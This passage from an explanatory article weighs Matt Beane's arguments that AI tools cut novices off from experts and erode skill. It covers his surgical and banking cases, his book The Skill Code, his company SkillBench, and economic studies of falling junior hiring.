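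Much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the size of the benefit is out of date, and the balance between help and distraction may be too. Lepine and colleagues cite research suggesting that more capable models may make the clutter worse, but they did not test such a model.

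## What does he argue in public about AI and skill, and how well is it supported?

Beane argues that most people learn a job by helping someone who is better at it, and that novices stop learning when intelligent machines let experts do more of the work alone. He made this argument in a 2018 TED talk, which had nearly two million views by 2024, according to UC Santa Barbara. In the talk, he said he had first found the problem in surgery but now had evidence "it's happening all over" (transcript on Amara, a subtitling website).

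### From surgery to other workplaces

Surgery was an unusual starting point for a claim about AI, since the robots Beane had watched moved only when a surgeon moved them. He took from surgery the idea that a machine can free an expert from needing a helper, and applied it to AI. To see whether this happened elsewhere, he contacted other field researchers who had each spent at least a year observing people at work. They shared data and he looked for patterns. He later told the podcast host Kaihan Krippendorff that he had considered about a dozen settings and cut them to four for an article.

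That article, "Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines", first appeared in Harvard Business Review in 2019. In it, Beane named four obstacles to learning:

- Organizations move trainees away from their "learning edge", the work they can only just manage.
- They distance experts from the hands-on work.
- They expect people to master old and new methods at the same time.
- They assume that the usual ways of learning still work.

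Of the cases he cites, the banking one is the most similar to surgery. Callen Anthony, who later worked with him on inverted apprenticeship, studied a firm that used algorithms to help value companies in mergers and acquisitions. Junior analysts pulled raw reports from the system and passed them to senior partners, who did the analysis without involving the analysts. This saved the partners time and kept beginners' mistakes away from clients, but the analysts no longer saw how the partners valued a company.

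One group ignored the new arrangement and did the analysis jointly. The work took longer and included mistakes that were hard to catch. But the analysts learned the whole process, and the group found that supposedly interchangeable software packages sometimes produced valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

The other three cases fit less well. Benjamin Shestakofsky studied a start-up whose managers hired people in the Philippines and Las Vegas to deal with its users, and so lost touch with what the users wanted. Beane treats the managers as the novices and the users as their mentors, and admitted to Krippendorff that this is "weird". Shreeharsh Kelkar studied professors who had to learn edX, a platform for online courses, while teaching ordinary classes. Sarah Brayne studied Los Angeles police officers who got patrol assignments from an algorithm but little guidance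 on what to do when they arrived.

These people all had trouble learning, but no machine let an expert work without a junior helper in any of the three cases. The police had no experts in the new method to learn from. Beane therefore overstated the similarity when he told the TED audience that "the story was the same" in every industry. He has since given a police example that fits better, in which recruits fill in the paperwork that feeds a prediction system and spend less time out with their mentors.

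Beane also described in his talk a case in which a robot helped trainees. A bomb disposal technician used to walk up to the bomb while a junior officer watched from hundreds of feet away. Now the two sit side by side in a bomb-proof truck, and the trainee steers a robot while the expert talks them through it. Beane said trainees learn better this way than they did before robots. Like a surgical robot, this one is controlled by its operator, so the difference must lie in who operates it and where the expert sits. This supports his view that organizations could use the same technology without shutting novices out.

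### The Skill Code

In *The Skill Code* (2024), Beane tries to identify what people in any job need to build skill. He defined skill to Krippendorff as "the ability to reliably get results in uncertain conditions under pressure". Knowledge, by contrast, is understanding how to do something. A business student who can write down the best way to form a strategy has knowledge, but needs skill to form one in a real company, where mistakes are costly.

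Beane names three conditions for building skill: challenge, complexity and connection. Challenge means working close to, but not at, the limit of one's ability. He describes residents at the robot's console who sweat and concentrate so hard that they probably wouldn't notice someone talking to them. One surgeon would calmly tell a resident that a piece of work was marvellous, then tell them to do it again a thousand times faster. At the resident's pace, a three-hour operation would have taken twelve hours.

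Complexity means learning about whatever surrounds the task. Beane's example is the remote control a speaker uses to change slides. Someone who has learned to use the button can then ask what it connects to and what the technicians are doing, and will have some idea what to do if the power fails. He advises people to study as little as they can before trying a task, and to return to the manual after they fail.

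Connection means trust and respect between people. It gives novices a reason to put up with the discomfort of learning, and it helps them get access to the work. For example, a junior who does a small job well may get invited to a client meeting, and a senior colleague who is proud of them may recommend them for something bigger.

Beane gives a ten-point checklist for each condition. He suggests leaders look for places in their organization where all three conditions are healthy, work out why, and spread what they find.

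His evidence comes from his own fieldwork, other researchers' field data and published research in more than a dozen disciplines, from the study of human movement to neuroscience. But he found the three conditions partly by looking at successes. He told Dawson (2025), in *Matt Beane on the 3 Cs of skill development*, that most of the people he studied were failing to learn, so he looked at what the few who succeeded had in common. People who failed might have met the same conditions. He could check this in surgery, where he also interviewed average trainees.

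The surgical study also supports some of his conditions better than others. Residents' struggles at the console are good evidence that challenge matters, and the simulator practice that won over attendings is evidence that connection does. But some residents learned with little expert help, which is hard to reconcile with Beane's statement in the TED talk that successful learners made sure an expert was nearby.

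He also dismisses formal training too quickly, saying it gives people only the minimum they need to start. One of his main figures comes from a 2011 Accenture survey in which only one worker in five had learned a new job skill through formal training in the previous five years. That may show only that few workers got much training.

The book's broadest claims have the weakest support. In *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, an extract adapted from the book, Beane lists more than twenty further occupations, from journalism to long-haul trucking, in which he says technology is breaking the bond between experts and novices "almost every time". The list includes bomb disposal, which he had used in his talk as an example of robots improving training. Readers can't tell from the list how strong the evidence is for any one occupation, so its length adds little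 support.

He calls the result a "multitrillion-dollar problem". He gets that figure by taking an estimate that missing skills cost manufacturers around the world a trillion dollars and scaling it up to cover other industries. But the estimate doesn't separate the effect of new technology from other causes of skill shortages, such as pay, ageing workforces and poor schools. By 2025 he was calling it a "trillion-dollar problem", and he told Dawson that his arithmetic was "all estimation of course".

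Beane has also added details to his story about Kristen, the surgical resident. In the extract, he sets it in Rochester, Minnesota, in 2020, although he had already told the same story on stage in 2018. He also describes a robotic operation in her first job that takes seven hours instead of three, and in which the patient loses about ten times as much blood as they should. Surgeons with too little practice may well perform this badly, but his study could not show how their patients fared.

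### The company

Beane and Juho Kim founded Tacitly in May 2024, a month before the book came out. In his CV, Beane describes its SkillBench platform as a way for experts and novices to build skill together using video and other records of skilled work. The company now calls itself SkillBench and mainly sells measurement of how people use AI. Kim's KAIST staff profile describes it as a workforce analytics platform.

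SkillBench offers private coaching to software developers on how they use AI, and advice to executives on how to organize their workforce. SkillBench's *Careers* names Microsoft and CommBank, an Australian bank, as paying customers, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman as an adviser. In a 2026 job advert, *Head of Product*, the company reported a team of 13 and more than $5 million in its sales pipeline (deals it hopes to close, not revenue).

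In *How Engineers Actually Use GenAI*, a conference talk in Las Vegas, Beane (2025) explained how the measurement works. An extension in the developer's code editor records each exchange with the AI and each change to the code, and analyses them on the developer's machine. Beane and his team can then trace which parts of the finished code came from the developer and which from the AI, and compare this with the code's quality.

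Beane showed two weeks of data on nine CommBank developers. The AI had written 25.1 million characters and the developers 3.4 million, and the developers had accepted roughly 40 percent of what it offered. Some of them didn't use AI at all, although the bank considered the group among its most advanced users. None of these figures measured skill, and Beane warned the audience not to trust statistics from so few people. He was planning an experiment in which developers would get prompts meant to change how they used AI. It would be preregistered, which means that researchers record the design before they see the results.

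He also described early results from a study he could not yet name, in which a certain feature of people's conversations with AI did twice as much harm as the AI's material did good. This was almost certainly the study of finance professionals, but its 2026 analysis found a much smaller gap between the harm and the benefit.

Beane closed the talk by asking for one more customer. He makes money from a problem that he also studies and warns about, and executives are easier to sell to when they are worried. He had been making the argument for at least six years before he founded the company, so money can't explain where it came from. But the company does give him a reason to describe the problem as urgent and widespread, and to say, as he did to Korte in July 2026, that companies "have no way to know" whether they are using AI well. He was open in Las Vegas about being both a researcher and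 a chief executive. Few academics get to see the kind of data his customers have, and his access to it could benefit research if he also publishes the results that don't suit the business.

### Advice to employers

In 2025 Beane and five doctoral students were interviewing people at more than 80 organizations about how they used AI to develop software. He told Dawson about an arrangement that several organizations seemed to have invented independently. A senior engineer gives four or five juniors only hours to do a job with AI that would normally take weeks. Most of the code they hand in works, but some of it is bad in subtle ways. The senior engineer then goes through the code with each junior, pointing to the weak parts and leaving the junior to find and fix the faults.

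This would give juniors a challenge and an expert's attention. But the study was unpublished, and Beane didn't say whether anyone had measured what the juniors learned.

He also urged companies to demand AI products that leave users more skilled. He said a firm that simply hands out licences will lose skills faster than it expects and fall behind its competitors. He first guaranteed this, then qualified it as a "guarantee with a big asterisk", because in many cases employing fewer juniors would be the right decision.

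In the interview with Korte a year later, he said he used to treat skill development as separate from productivity but now defines it as the change in a person's or organization's productivity over time. He also said layoffs should be the last move a leader makes. Boards want a return on their spending on AI, and he described executives who decide that a department should be 50 percent more productive and conclude that they need half as many people. That calculation is wrong, because a department that is 50 percent more productive still needs two thirds of its staff to do the same work.

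His new definition makes the argument easier to put to a finance director, but a company that upgrades its AI model every year could keep becoming more productive without its staff learning anything. His older definition, the ability to get results under pressure, doesn't have this problem.

Beane said he thinks many firms are accepting a ceiling that stays where it is or slowly falls in exchange for a 1.4-fold rise in productivity now. As an invented example, suppose one firm jumps from 100 units a year to 140 and stays there, while another starts at 100 and grows by 5 percent a year because its people keep learning. After seven years of growth, the second firm makes 141 units a year, more than the first. Its total output catches up after about 14 years, when each firm has made about 1,960 units.

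The result depends heavily on the growth rate. At 2 percent a year, the second firm would need about 17 years just to match the first firm's annual output. The example also assumes that the first firm never improves again, which is doubtful while AI is improving so fast. And it assumes that a firm has to choose between the jump and the growth, while Beane thinks a well-run firm can have both.

### What is happening to junior jobs

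Beane worries that firms will hire fewer juniors and that the juniors they do hire will learn less. Economists have mostly studied hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used résumé data on about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had advertised for someone to build the technology into its work. Fewer than 4 percent of the firms had done so, but these firms were large and had about 16 percent of the jobs.

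Junior employment at the adopting firms began to fall relative to other firms early in 2023, and was about 9 percent lower after six quarters. Senior employment showed no similar change. The decline came mostly from hiring fewer juniors, as those already working there left at a lower rate than before. In a May 2026 revision of the paper, Hosseini and Lichtinger note that the decline came surprisingly soon after ChatGPT's release. They suggest that firms may have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, in which case some of the decline could be temporary.

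Remote work might explain much of the wider fall in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations in which AI can do the most tasks are largely the ones people can do from home, such as software development and accounting. Analysed separately, exposure to AI and to remote work predicted similar falls in juniors' share of new hires. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero.

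They also found that firms that had offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired proportionately fewer juniors. They could not test AI adoption in the same way because they had no equally broad data on which firms had actually adopted it. They do not rule out large effects of AI, and they say their criticism does not apply to studies that avoid exposure scores for whole occupations.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's main comparison is of that kind, since they identify individual firms that adopted AI. They also found no decline in junior employment in the two years before a firm's first advert for an AI specialist, which makes remote work a less likely explanation. But they can't rule it out entirely, because a firm that adopted AI may also have had a remote-work policy that discouraged it from hiring juniors in particular. AI probably reduced junior hiring at firms that adopted it early, but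 its share of the decline across whole countries is still disputed.

Lambert and Schindler argue that working from home makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms get less from hiring them. If they are right, this would partly support Beane, whose account of experts and novices becoming separated is similar but gives a different cause. Beane told Korte that he runs a virtual company, and that it takes a lot of extra work to replace what people used to learn from one another in an office.

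But hiring data don't measure skill. Kristen had a job throughout her training, so a count of surgical residents would not have revealed a problem. A firm could also hire half as many juniors as before and teach each of them well. Less hiring is a serious problem because fewer people get the chance to learn, but it is weak evidence of how much those who are hired learn.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's evidence on tasks comes a little closer. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in adverts for junior jobs, but senior people's tasks didn't noticeably replace them. If AI were freeing juniors to do harder work, some of that work should have appeared in the adverts. Still, an advert lists what an employer plans for a new hire, who may end up doing something else. To find out whether juniors are building skill in Beane's sense, researchers would need to follow them for several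 years and test how well they handle difficult work, including when the AI is wrong or unavailable.
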